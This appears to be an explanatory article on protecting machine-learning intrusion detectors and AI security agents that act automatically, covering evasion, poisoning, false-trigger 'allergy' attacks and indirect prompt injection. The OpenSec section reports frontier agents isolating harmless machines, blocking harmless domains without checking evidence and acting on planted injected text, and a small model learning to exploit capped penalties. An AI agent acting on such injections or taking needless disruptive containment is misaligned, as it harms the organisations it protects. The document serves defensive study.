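# Protecting machine-learning models that detect attacks and respond to them automatically

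## How detection systems came to act on their own

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors events in a computer or network and analyses them for signs of an attack. It receives these events as telemetry, meaning logs, traffic records, sensor readings and alerts from other tools. For a long time, such systems only produced alerts for people to investigate. Many now also end sessions, block addresses, disconnect laptops and disable accounts. Security staff call these actions containment when the aim is to limit an intrusion. In larger organisations, the team and tools that handle detection and response make up a security operations centre (SOC).

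Machine learning was first used for detection, where a model scores how suspicious an event is. More recently, language models have taken over part of the investigation that follows an alert, and in some products they also choose the response. Anyone who can manipulate such a model can hide an attack or make the system's responses harm the organisation that runs it.

### One login, four systems

Suppose someone signs in to a payroll clerk's account at 3 a.m. on a Sunday from a country where the clerk has never worked. They enter the right password on the seventh try and start opening shared folders. This may be a thief, or it may be the clerk mistyping the password while on holiday.

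*An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which Dorothy Denning presented in 1986 and published as a journal article in 1987, described software that keeps a statistical profile of how each user normally behaves, compares new audit records with the profile, and reports departures from it. If a payroll clerk's login doesn't fit the profile, the system produces an alert, and nothing else happens until an analyst opens it, possibly days later. The analyst calls the clerk, decides whether the login is a threat, and then disables the account or closes the alert.

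Intrusion prevention made the response to an attack automatic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) titled its 2001 manual *Intrusion Detection Systems* and replaced it in February 2007 with the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*. The *Guide* defines a prevention system as one that does everything a detection system does and can also try to stop the incident. It can terminate the session, block the account or the address, or reconfigure a firewall. Some products strip an infected attachment from an email and let the cleaned message through. An administrator might write a rule that ends any session from a new country after more than five failed passwords. The software would then end a matching payroll login after about a second, because the administrator had already decided how to handle every login that fits the rule.

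Security systems have long acted automatically. An ordinary firewall permits or denies each connection by fixed rules, without anyone approving the individual decisions. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads the AI practice at the firm Dariel, makes the same point in IT-Online and adds that orchestration tools have been running predefined playbooks for years.

A playbook is a written response procedure that software executes across several security tools. The software is known in the trade as SOAR, which stands for security orchestration, automation and response. The research firm Gartner coined the acronym in 2015 for "security operations, analytics and reporting" and gave it its present meaning in 2017, according to CyberDefenders' *Security Orchestration, Automation, and Response (SOAR)*. The vendor Palo Alto Networks describes playbooks as decision trees, and TechTarget's *Is SOAR dead or alive?*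 calls the approach deterministic. For the payroll login, the software might look up the address in a list of known bad ones. If the address is there, the software disables the account and opens a ticket. If not, it sends the clerk a request for confirmation and waits ten minutes. The playbook's author decided on these responses, possibly months earlier, and the platform carries them out. A learned detector may well supply the alert that starts the playbook, but it doesn't change the branches.

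In the second half of the 2010s the British company Darktrace began selling a responder (the part of a system that chooses and carries out an action) that relied on a learned model of each network's normal behaviour. Agents, which are language models that can call tools to do things such as search logs or isolate a machine, followed from about 2024. Given the payroll login, an agent can query the sign-in history, check the address against threat intelligence, find the clerk's out-of-office message, and then decide whether to close the alert, demand a second proof of identity or disable the account. People no longer have to foresee each case and write a rule for it. They still decide which tools the agent has and which actions need human approval, but within those limits the model selects the action and software executes it.

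### From telemetry to action and back

The systems differ in who fills which place, but they share one working loop:

telemetry → features or text context → model → decision rule → action → outcomes → training data → model

Numerical detectors can make little use of raw telemetry, so software first turns it into features, which are measurements such as the number of failed passwords in the past ten minutes or the distance from the previous login. A language model instead takes text, such as the alert, some log lines and perhaps an old ticket, joined together in its context, the input it works from. Outsiders supply some of this material. For example, whoever signed in to the payroll account chose when to do it and what to type in the user-name box.

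The model turns its input into a score, and the decision rule turns the score into a yes or no. It is easy to run these two parts together, but an organisation can change one without touching the other. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, use the standard formulation, in which each event receives an anomaly score and the system flags the event if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Raising τ cuts false alarms and lets more attacks through. If the scores of normal and hostile events both follow bell curves with the same spread σ, centred on μ₀ and μ₁, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

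τ* = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2 + [σ² / (μ₁ − μ₀)] × ln η, where η = F(1 − p) / (Mp)

Here, p is the share of events that are hostile, F is the loss from a false alarm, and M is the loss from a missed attack.

Suppose normal logins score 0 on average and hostile ones 2, with σ = 1, and 2% of logins are hostile. If the two errors are equally harmful, η is 49 and τ* is about 2.95. The detector then flags only about 17% of hostile logins and fewer than 2 in 1,000 normal ones. If a missed attack is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, τ* drops to 1, and the detector flags 84% of hostile logins and 16% of normal ones. The model is the same in both cases, and only the judgement about harm has changed. F rises sharply when a false alarm disables an account instead of wasting a few minutes of an analyst's time. Real scores rarely follow such simple distributions, so the formula is more useful for thinking about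 thresholds than for setting them.

In a language-model agent, the model and the decision rule tend to merge, because the same generated text contains both the verdict and the proposed action. The operator can keep them distinct only by putting a separate check between the model and its tools.

A person can also review alerts before the system responds. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a system with three detection layers and analysts who confirm 90% of the real attacks they review and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. When the analysts could review only 12% of alerts, the system caught 97.1% of attacks and responded to 12.6% of benign events. When they reviewed every alert, it responded to only 0.7% of benign events but caught only 88.5% of attacks. This drop in attacks caught follows almost directly from the simulation's assumption that every unreviewed alert on a real attack leads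 to a successful response. Full review therefore multiplies the 98.4% of attacks that the detectors catch by the 90% that analysts confirm. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that human review becomes more favorable if the automated response fails or an adversary exploits it.

After the system acts, analysts mark its alerts as true or false, someone restores any wrongly disabled account, and engineers use the record to retrain the model or to adjust the configuration, which security staff call tuning. This feedback is incomplete because an action that prevents harm also removes some of the evidence of whether there was any harm to prevent. For example, disabling the payroll account ends the session, so the telemetry may never show whether the person using it was a thief.

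### What an attacker can do to the loop

Evasion means changing malicious activity so that an already trained detector classifies it as normal. The idea is older than machine learning in this field. The 2007 *Guide* defines it as changing the format or timing of an activity so that it looks different but has the same effect. For example, a signature that looks for an attachment called "freepics.exe" misses "freepics2.exe". To evade a learned detector, the attacker looks for a change that moves the sample across the model's decision boundary. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that altered network traffic or an altered program must follow the rules of its format and application, a constraint that does not apply to image classifiers. Methods that work on pixels therefore often produce samples that could not exist on a real network.

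Poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns, so that it later errs in the attacker's favour. The attacker inserts or modifies training samples, or sometimes tampers with the model's parameters directly. According to NIST, the first poisoning attacks targeted security software, beginning with worm-signature generators in 2006 and followed by spam filters in 2008. A detector that keeps retraining on live traffic is exposed to poisoning because anyone who can send traffic can contribute to its training data.

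Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives inside data that someone asked the model to read. NIST lists the indirect form among the attacks on generative AI. A defensive agent could encounter it in an email, a ticket, a web page or a log entry. "If an attacker can get text in front of the agent," Slankamenac told IT-Online, they can try to slip instructions into it.

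An attacker can use any of these to make hostile activity pass as harmless, or to make a legitimate user or machine look hostile so that the system acts against it. The second is a false-trigger attack, and most of its harm comes from the automatic response.

The difficulty of attacking a model depends on what the attacker knows about it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its training data and architecture, and can compute which changes to an input will change the model's score. Few real intruders know this much, but researchers assume it in order to test systems against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to send queries and observe the answers. Finding an input that evades detection is easier when the system returns a confidence score rather than only a label. NIST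 reports that recent query methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 attempts, though the defender of a live network can record each attempt.

An attacker with no access to the model can train a substitute and craft an attack against that, because such attacks tend to transfer from one model to another. In grey-box cases, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model. NIST singles out one such case for cybersecurity, in which the attacker does not have the model but knows which features it uses. Attackers also differ in what they know about the model's defences. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it, and NIST wants new defences to be tested against such attackers before anyone relies on them.

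### Deployment in late 2026

As of autumn 2026, most SOCs use AI in some form, and many use it to investigate. There is much less evidence that models choose and carry out containment on their own.

Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools and that 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Most of the other users work with the tools individually, without consistent validation. The survey, published by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, drew 444 qualified responses from analysts, administrators and managers. The survey's question covers everything from an anomaly detector to a chatbot in a browser, so the 79% figure is weak evidence of how many respondents let these tools act automatically.

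*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), which reports a second SANS survey, puts active use of AI in cybersecurity at 78%, up from 50% a year earlier. The most common use is incident investigation, at 47%, and 39% name automated incident response. The automated response category does not separate agents that pick a response from playbooks triggered by a model's alert, or isolating a machine from opening a ticket. Of those using AI, 7% called their deployments fully autonomous, meaning that they run with very little oversight. That is between 5% and 6% of the whole sample, and it covers AI deployments in general, not just containment. Bromiley works for a security company, Prophet Security, and the figures are practitioners' descriptions of their own organisations.

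SentinelOne claims that its Purple AI product handles more than 8,500 critical autonomous investigations a day and that over a third of eligible customers have it running, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, from August 2026. The daily figure counts investigations, and the company gave no count of accounts disabled or machines isolated. SentinelOne announced autonomous response in the present tense in the same article, but according to its closing line, the workflow features that connect investigation to response will become generally available only "later this quarter".

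Google's position that month looked similar. SC Media, in an article that reads like promotion, credits Google's agents with cutting a half-hour investigation to a minute. It calls containment by agents "the next step", with human analysts supervising and making the high-impact decisions. Slankamenac also sees most of the value so far in the work between an alert and a decision, but he says an agent can carry out narrow containment, such as isolating one laptop or blocking a known malicious domain, within seconds when the evidence is clear.

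In Bromiley's survey, 63% of respondents saw significant shortcomings in AI threat detection or response, up from 45% in 2025, and about two-thirds said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year. Only 25% track recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught, and 17% formally track its false-positive rate. When asked where they would trust AI decisions without human interaction, 37% chose incident response and 30% chose confirming that a threat is real, which is odd because a good response depends on correct confirmation.

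## Why automatic action makes the model a target

An attacker gains little by manipulating a detector that only raises alerts. Evading it hides an event from one tool, and causing a false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time. When the detector's score triggers an automatic response, both errors become much more useful to the attacker, and the response itself reveals something about the detector.

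In the payroll login example, if the intruder makes the sign-in look ordinary enough to score below the threshold, the responder does nothing, and if the organisation no longer has analysts review routine logins, nobody looks at it. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, call such attacks stealthy because the targeted organisation takes no defensive action.

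Causing the opposite error, a false alarm, can take less skill. If the responder disables any account that has a run of suspicious sign-ins, anyone who knows a clerk's user name can lock that clerk out on payday by typing wrong passwords from abroad. The attacker doesn't need to get into the account, because the organisation's own software disables it, using privileges that the attacker may have no other way to reach.

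Automatic action also shows the attacker what the detector catches. A dropped connection or disabled account immediately reveals that the last attempt looked suspicious, whereas an alert goes into a queue that outsiders can't see. Apruzzese and colleagues observe that most evasion attacks made without full knowledge of the model involve probing it for such reactions.

Attackers benefit directly when a security model makes mistakes. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, contrast this with image recognition, where most research on fooling models is done but real adversaries are rare. Ransomware developers, for example, make no money if a security product stops their program from running. Attackers trying to evade detection must keep the disguised attack working, but this constraint mostly doesn't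 apply to a false-trigger attack, because the traffic only has to look hostile.

### Why most automatic blocks can be wrong

Even when nobody is attacking the model, most of the blocks can be wrong if a responder blocks everything its detector flags. Suppose an organisation records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector flags 99% of the malicious events and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. The responder would block 99 malicious events and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its blocks would be right.

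In general, if b is the share of events that are malicious, d the share of malicious events that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless events that it flags, then

P(attack | flag) = d·b / [d·b + f·(1 − b)]

Improving the detection rate d barely helps here, since a perfect rate would add one true alarm a day. The share of blocks that are right depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate f. At one false alarm per 10,000 harmless events, about half of the blocks would be right, and at one per 100,000, about 91% would be. Few respondents in Bromiley's SANS survey formally track this rate, which is worrying.

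The example's numbers are invented, but malicious events are rare in practice too, and Apruzzese and colleagues list this among the reasons machine learning has struggled in security. Real systems do better than the example when they combine evidence before acting. A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 (d divided by f), from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10. A second signal that is 100 times as common in attacks as in harmless events would raise the probability to about 91%, if its errors are independent of the first detector's. An attacker who can write to both sources of evidence removes that independence.

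The example also shows why a false-trigger attack can be hard to notice. If a responder already blocks about 1,000 legitimate events a day by mistake, one more block triggered by an attacker looks like the rest.

### When an uncertain alert justifies action

An automatic response that is wrong nine times in ten may still be acceptable if it does little harm and the attack would be ruinous. Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that the event is an attack. Let C_false be the loss from acting against something harmless and C_miss the loss from leaving a real attack alone. These are F and M in the earlier threshold formula.

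If the system acts, its expected cost is (1 − q) × C_false. If it doesn't, its expected cost is q × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when q × C_miss is greater than (1 − q) × C_false, which rearranges to

q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a missed attack does 9 units of harm (C_miss = 9). If a wrong action does 1 unit, perhaps because the clerk only has to sign in again, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If it does 90 units, perhaps because it takes the payroll server offline on payday, the threshold is 90/99, or about 91%. The detector in the base-rate example is right in 9% of its flags, just short of the 10% needed to justify even the less harmful action.

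The derivation assumes that there are only two options and that correct decisions cause no loss. It also assumes that acting against a real attack prevents the entire loss, though it often prevents less. If disabling the account prevents only half the loss, because the intruder already has a foothold elsewhere, the threshold for disabling it rises from 10% to about 18%.

A threshold chosen for single events can also be much too low for a whole network, because one model's errors tend to come in clusters, and a cluster can do more harm than the same errors would separately. Isolating one laptop by mistake is a nuisance, but if 500 laptops install an update that the model misclassifies, isolating them all in the same minute causes an outage.

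### What manipulation does to the threshold

The rule also requires q to be a true probability. A detector's score can approximate one if it is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of past events with a score of 2% were attacks. Past calibration applies to the next event only while new events come from much the same mix as the old ones. An attacker who knows how to produce a given score can change that mix.

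Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 logins a day a 2% chance of being hostile, and 20 of them are. The responder acts only at 10% or above, so it correctly lets them all through. Then an attacker works out how to make hostile logins look like this group and sends 200 more. Now 220 of 1,200 are hostile, or about 18%. That is above the threshold, but the responder still lets them all through because the model still scores them at 2%.

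In a false-trigger attack, the attacker generates alerts about healthy machines so that the responder isolates them. Suppose 100 alerts a month score 95%, and in 95 of them the machine named in the alert really is compromised. The threshold for isolation is 91%, so the responder isolates every machine named. An attacker then generates another 100 alerts with the same score that name healthy machines. Now only 95 of the 200 alerts, or 47.5%, are correct, but the responder still isolates every machine named.

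The detector may be right about those extra alerts in one sense, because someone did send hostile-looking traffic, perhaps under a forged source address. But the machine or account named in the alert may not be responsible. The cost rule requires the probability that this particular target deserves the action, which a detector that scores events doesn't provide.

The attacker also has some control over how much harm errors cause. Accidental false alarms affect machines more or less regardless of their importance, so an average C_false represents their harm fairly well. But an attacker who wants a false alarm will target the server whose loss would do the most harm. Moving the threshold reduces exposure to either false triggers or evasion, but increases exposure to the other.

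### False triggers before language models

Researchers ran into this problem two decades ago in defences against internet worms. Tools such as Stick and Snot could already make an intrusion detector produce floods of meaningless alarms by sending traffic that matched its signatures. As long as people handled the alarms, the main harm was the time they wasted.

Automatic signature generation increased the harm that a misled model could do. These systems looked for traffic that behaved like a worm, extracted a pattern that the suspicious packets had in common, and blocked everything that matched it. They left people out so that they could respond quickly. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, explain that there may be little time between the discovery of a vulnerability and the first exploits for it.

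In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed how an outsider could turn an automatic signature generator against the network it protected. As in an allergy, the defence attacks something harmless. Designers of earlier systems had mentioned the danger in passing, but Chung and Mok demonstrated it on a working system, Autograph. Autograph treated computers that made many failed connections as scanners and collected their later traffic as possible worm material.

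In the experiment, two machines first behaved like scanners and then sent fragments of an ordinary request for a web page. Autograph found the fragments repeated in suspicious traffic and turned them into blocking signatures. Chung and Mok targeted three university web pages and varied Autograph's settings. Whenever the fragments were long enough to form a signature, at least eight of ten rounds produced one or more, even though Chung and Mok had loaded Autograph's list of harmless content with pieces of the requests they were attacking. Many of the signatures would have blocked every request from Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser.

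The test was somewhat favourable to the attack. Chung and Mok replayed recorded traffic from their own two machines, so no other scans or worms could interfere with the attack on Autograph. They argued that an attacker with more machines could send enough traffic to overcome such interference, but they didn't test this.

Checking each new signature against a sample of normal traffic can miss signatures that will block legitimate traffic later. Chung and Mok described an attack on traffic that doesn't exist yet, such as tomorrow's articles on a news site that puts the date in its addresses. The signature matches nothing in the sample, so it passes the check and starts blocking readers the next day. The defender therefore also has to look at what each signature blocks once it is in use. Chung and Mok also thought the check was too slow and needed too much memory for the hardware of the time.

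Chung and Mok analysed the designs of eight other systems and traced the weakness to signatures built without regard to what makes a worm harmful. If a system only looks for bytes that suspicious packets share, an attacker can supply any bytes. They judged one system, Vigilante, not to be vulnerable. It replayed a detected attack in an isolated environment, identified which properties of the input had allowed the attack to take control, and blocked only input with those properties. This makes a false trigger much harder to cause, because an innocent web request doesn't have those properties.

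### A taxonomy that separates hiding from disrupting

Earlier in 2006, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, proposed a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems that anticipated the allergy attack in theory. The taxonomy describes each attack by its influence, its specificity and the kind of security violation it causes.

Influence is causative if the attacker affects the training data and exploratory if the attacker leaves training alone and works on the finished model. Specificity is targeted if the attacker cares about particular events and indiscriminate if any error will do. The violation is one of integrity if hostile activity passes as normal, and one of availability if errors make the system unusable or block legitimate activity. Leaving specificity aside, there are four combinations:

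| | Integrity: an attack passes | Availability: legitimate activity suffers |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Poisoned samples teach a detector to accept certain malware | An allergy attack makes the system learn to block normal requests |
| **Exploratory** | Malware changes its form to evade a trained detector | Forged suspicious traffic makes a responder isolate a healthy machine |

An allergy attack can be indiscriminate, such as blocking everyone who uses a common browser, or targeted, such as blocking one page. Spam filters have the same weakness. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. They also used a targeted attack to stop a victim from receiving specific legitimate emails.

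The availability category fits automatic response a little awkwardly. Using a version of the taxonomy, Apruzzese and colleagues describe availability attacks as making a model useless, for example through a flood of false alarms, and they expect the defender to notice and perhaps shut the model down for recalibration. That is reasonable for a tool that only raises alerts. When the model also triggers automatic responses, one false alarm about the right server may be enough for the attacker, and the model can appear to work normally throughout.

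In 2019, Apruzzese and colleagues found few documented availability attacks on security models and no specific studies of such attacks on models already in use, so the lower right cell of the table was nearly empty. Language-model agents have since made these attacks easier to study, because they read text written by outsiders and can isolate machines based on it.

### OpenSec and agents that act too readily

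OpenSec, a simulator released in January 2026, tests what such agents do when they face hostile evidence and have real authority. Its developer's paper, *Frontier Security Agents Lack Restraint* (2026), describes the design. In each episode, an attacker sends a phishing email, steals credentials, moves to another machine, reaches the data, and tries to send it out. A second language model plays the attacker, though a fixed program limits what it can do at each stage.

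The defending agent has 15 steps. It can search logs and open emails and alerts, and it can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. Each piece of evidence is labeled untrusted, corroborated or verified. Every scenario also contains text planted to steer the agent, a form of indirect prompt injection. A program then compares the actions the agent executed with the known facts of the intrusion. The agent gets no containment credit for writing in its report that a machine should be isolated.

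The original evaluation covered GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 40 episodes each. The developer later added four more models:

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Containment actions preceded by trusted evidence | Violations from contextualised injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 15% |
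| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 20% |
| *Added later* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 35.2% | 15% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 26.7% | 25% |

According to the developer, every model identified the real threat when it acted. But the original four models also took containment action against something harmless in 45% to 82.5% of episodes. On average, GPT-5.2 first acted at about the fourth step and Sonnet 4.5 between the tenth and eleventh.

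These percentages count episodes with at least one wrong action, usually alongside correct ones. The post introduces them as episodes that the models should have left alone, but every episode contains a real intrusion. For GPT-5.2, the post also reports 0.45 wrong containment actions for every correct one. If that ratio comes from totals over all 40 episodes, about 31% of the model's containment actions were wrong. That is a lot for an agent that isolates servers, but it doesn't support the post's remark that an agent at this level creates more incidents than it resolves.

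The scenario counts are also inconsistent. The post describes 60 evaluation scenarios, 20 in each of three difficulty tiers, but it reports 40 standard-tier episodes per model and elsewhere calls them 40 separate seeds, or starting scenarios. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, also lists 60 scenarios in total and 40 standard-tier episodes per model. Perhaps each model met the same 20 scenarios twice, or some came from another tier.

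With 40 independent episodes, the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 60% for Sonnet 4.5 and from about 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2. Repeated scenarios would widen both intervals. The difference between those two models is probably real, but the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could easily be chance.

OpenSec counts an injection violation when the agent executes a tool call containing content from the planted text, such as a domain name that appears nowhere else. Crude commands to ignore previous instructions rarely worked. Contextualised payloads, which imitate material like security advisories or log entries, had violation rates of 15% to 25% in the original four models.

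Most of the wrong actions have not been traced to the attacker. Sonnet 4.5 took a wrong containment action in 18 of its 40 episodes. It had contextualised violations in 8 episodes (20%) and no violations of the other two types, so at least 10 of the 18 involved no recorded violation. The developer attributes many of the other wrong actions to learned habits. GPT-5.2 repeatedly isolated the second machine in the intrusion and blocked harmless billing and human-resources domains, often without first searching for logs that mentioned them.

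That explanation is plausible but untested. Every scenario contains planted text, so there are no clean episodes for comparing the error rate. The violation count may also miss some successful attacks. A false-trigger attacker would want an injection to make the agent isolate a real server. If the count includes only strings unique to the planted text, it would omit such an attack, because the server's name also appears in genuine logs.

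The test settings may have made the agents act sooner than they would in real use. The leaderboard lists a limit of 600 tokens (word fragments) per response, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ran without extended reasoning. The test also has no human baseline, so nobody knows how often an analyst with the same 15 steps would isolate the wrong machine. Even so, an attacker can easily exploit an agent that usually acts before looking for trusted evidence about its target.

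A small training experiment shows how such a habit can arise. OpenSec's scoring gives 1 point for a correct containment action and subtracts 0.5 for a wrong one. Forgoing a possible point is equivalent to a C_miss of 1, so, ignoring a small penalty per step, acting raises the expected score whenever the agent is more than 0.5/1.5, or about 33%, sure. The scoring also caps the penalty at 1 point for each type of action, so after two wrong isolations a third loses no more points. The developer trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on this scoring, and the trained model took wrong actions in 70% of episodes. The developer thinks it learned to accept the capped penalties. This doesn't explain the behavior of the eight larger models, which had no such training on OpenSec.

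### The cost of waiting for a person

Sending every decision to an analyst also carries risk. In 15 of its 40 OpenSec episodes, Sonnet 4.5 investigated and filed a report but contained nothing, and the attacker reached the final stage each time. This is limited evidence about the harm of holding back, because the simulated attacker advances whatever the defender does. The scoring also doesn't penalise missed containment, so OpenSec measures the harm of acting wrongly much better than the harm of acting late.

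The cost rule can take delay into account. Let L be the damage an attacker does while an alert waits for review, and suppose the analyst then decides correctly. Waiting has an expected cost of q × L, and acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_false. Immediate action is better when

q > C_false / (C_false + L)

This threshold has the same form as before, but it uses the damage done during the wait instead of the damage from the whole attack. Suppose a wrong action does 1 unit of damage and the whole attack would do 9. If a slow intruder does 1 unit before the analyst arrives, acting immediately is justified only above 50%. If ransomware does all 9 units in that time, acting immediately is justified above 10%. The case for automation is therefore strongest for fast attacks, as it was for worms, and much weaker for an intruder who spends weeks looking around.

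Reviewing alerts takes time, and analysts make mistakes. At ten minutes each, the 1,099 alerts in the base-rate example would take about 183 hours a day, or 23 people working eight-hour shifts. Chung and Mok made a related complaint about checking every generated signature by hand. In their experience, administrators switched the system off.

A responder can reasonably act on weak evidence if the action is reversible and disrupts little, such as a ten-minute hold on one laptop. That changes if an attacker can trigger the hold at will, because holding 500 laptops every ten minutes is no longer a minor disruption.

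## How attackers disguise malicious activity from a detector

To evade a detector, an attacker must lower an attack's score below the blocking threshold while keeping the attack working. Researchers have often tested only whether the score falls, so their success rates make evasion look easier than it is.

Take a toy detector that watches the payroll account after sign-in. It counts the unfamiliar machines that the account contacts (a), its large uploads (b) and the routine payroll tasks it completes (c), and it computes

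score = 2a + b − 1.5c

The responder disables the account at a score of 3 or more. An intruder who contacts two new machines and uploads one stolen file has a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, for a score of 5. Completing one routine task lowers the score to 3.5, which is still high enough to disable the account. Completing two lowers it to 2, so the account stays open even though the intruder has still stolen the file.

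Whoever controls the account can increase the 1.5c deduction without limit by adding routine work. The designer may have included the deduction for a good reason, such as sparing busy clerks from false alarms, but a detector is easy to evade if it gives unlimited credit for something that an attacker can add with little effort.

### Changes that exist only in a table

Many methods of fooling a model use its gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes. For the toy detector, the smallest combined change that lowers the score to the threshold turns (2, 1, 0) into about (1.45, 0.72, 0.41), and going slightly further avoids the block. But these features are counts, so an attacker can only use whole numbers. Rounding gives one machine, one upload and no tasks, which scores 3 and triggers the block.

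Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe this gap formally. Let z be the real object, such as a program or a stretch of traffic, and φ(z) the row of features that software extracts from it. An attacker usually can't run φ backwards, from a desired row to an object that would produce it. The attacker therefore has to search among changes T to the object itself:

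find T such that score(φ(T(z))) < τ

The search for a disguise has four constraints. The attacker must be able to make the change, and the altered version must still do what the original did. The change must also survive any cleaning that comes before the model, such as software that strips out unused code. The altered version must also look ordinary to an analyst who opens it.

Meeting these constraints often changes features that the attacker did not want to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. Suppose every second payroll task sends a large report to the bank. Two tasks then raise b to 2, the score is 4 + 2 − 3 = 3, and the responder still disables the account. A third task lowers the score to 1.5. If every task sent two reports, extra tasks would make the intruder look more suspicious.

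Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can evade a detector only if some allowed row of features evades it. A defender who could show that no allowed row does so would therefore have ruled out real evasion too. But finding a row that evades the detector doesn't guarantee that a real attack exists, unless the attacker can produce every allowed combination of values, as with the pixels of an image.

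There are many ways to alter a row of network-traffic data so that it no longer describes a working attack, or even possible traffic. *SoK* (2023), a review of 98 publications on attacks against network detectors and defences, gives the example of Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding connections open. Its packets arrive 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the server closes any connection that stays silent for more than 30 seconds. Suppose an algorithm changes the shortest and longest gaps between packets recorded in the table and finds three rows that fool the detector. The first, with gaps of 22 to 28 seconds, describes a working attack. The second, with gaps of 18 to 32 seconds, fails because the server closes the connection before the late packet arrives. The third is impossible because its shortest gap, 26 seconds, is greater than its longest, 24 seconds.

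Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often standard attack methods produce invalid rows. They trained a small neural network on NSL-KDD, a public collection of labelled connections, and used seven attack methods to disguise the malicious ones. They then removed rows that broke basic rules, for example by using two protocols at once or pairing a protocol with a service that doesn't run over it. Up to 80.3% of the rows were invalid. Removing them reduced the attacks' severity, a measure of the harm to the detector's performance, by between 52% and 99.8% for most methods. The most practical method changed only a few features, whereas methods that changed every feature at once suited this kind of data badly.

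These figures could be too high or too low. The published filter doesn't compare continuous features with one another, so a filter like it would accept the impossible Slowloris row. Nobody sent the surviving rows over a network to see if the attacks still worked. But the attack methods weren't designed to follow the rules, and an attacker who built the rules into the search would waste far fewer attempts. NSL-KDD derives from traffic generated in the late 1990s, so the study is better evidence about the attack methods than about the exposure of a current network.

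### Finding a disguise with and without the model

Pierazzi and colleagues gave their attack full access to DREBIN, a malware classifier for Android apps that adds up positive and negative weights, as the toy detector does. Their dataset contained about 170,000 apps, roughly a tenth of them malicious. The attack copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, in places where the code would never run, until DREBIN scored them as harmless. The attack took a few minutes per app on average.

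Every app that the tools managed to modify evaded DREBIN, and the attack worked equally well against a hardened version that spreads its weights over more features. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-analysis software failed. The modified apps were also tested only lightly, by installing and starting them in an emulator to check that they still worked. The attack was easier because DREBIN analyzes an app's code without running it, so adding code that did nothing could still make an app look more benign.

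An attacker without access to the detector can prepare disguises against a substitute model. Grini and colleagues tested how well this works by taking examples disguised against their small neural network and trying them on other kinds of model. Removing the examples that weren't valid traffic cut the attacks' severity by as much as 52% on one conventional classifier and by more than half for some methods on the larger neural networks, but it made one method slightly more effective against another conventional classifier. Disguises therefore transfer less well when the traffic has to be valid, but they still transfer to some extent.

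The substitute must also learn patterns similar to those the real detector learned. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes recent attacks that alter the timing of malicious packets or mix in extra ones without querying the target detector. Each attack relies on a substitute or a learned model of harmless traffic, which the attacker must train on data representative of the victim's network. An outsider may have trouble getting such data, but an intruder who already controls a machine on the network can record some of it.

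Querying the detector repeatedly requires less preparation, and automatic blocking shows the attacker which attempts were detected. Suppose the payroll intruder has four stolen accounts and doesn't know the toy detector's weights. The intruder repeats the same theft on each account, adding eight routine tasks on the first, four on the second, two on the third and one on the fourth. The responder disables only the fourth account, so the intruder loses one account and learns that two routine tasks are enough to avoid detection.

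The number of queries an attacker sends to a detector is a poor measure of the work an attack takes. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect. Both the winners and the third-placed team relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last.

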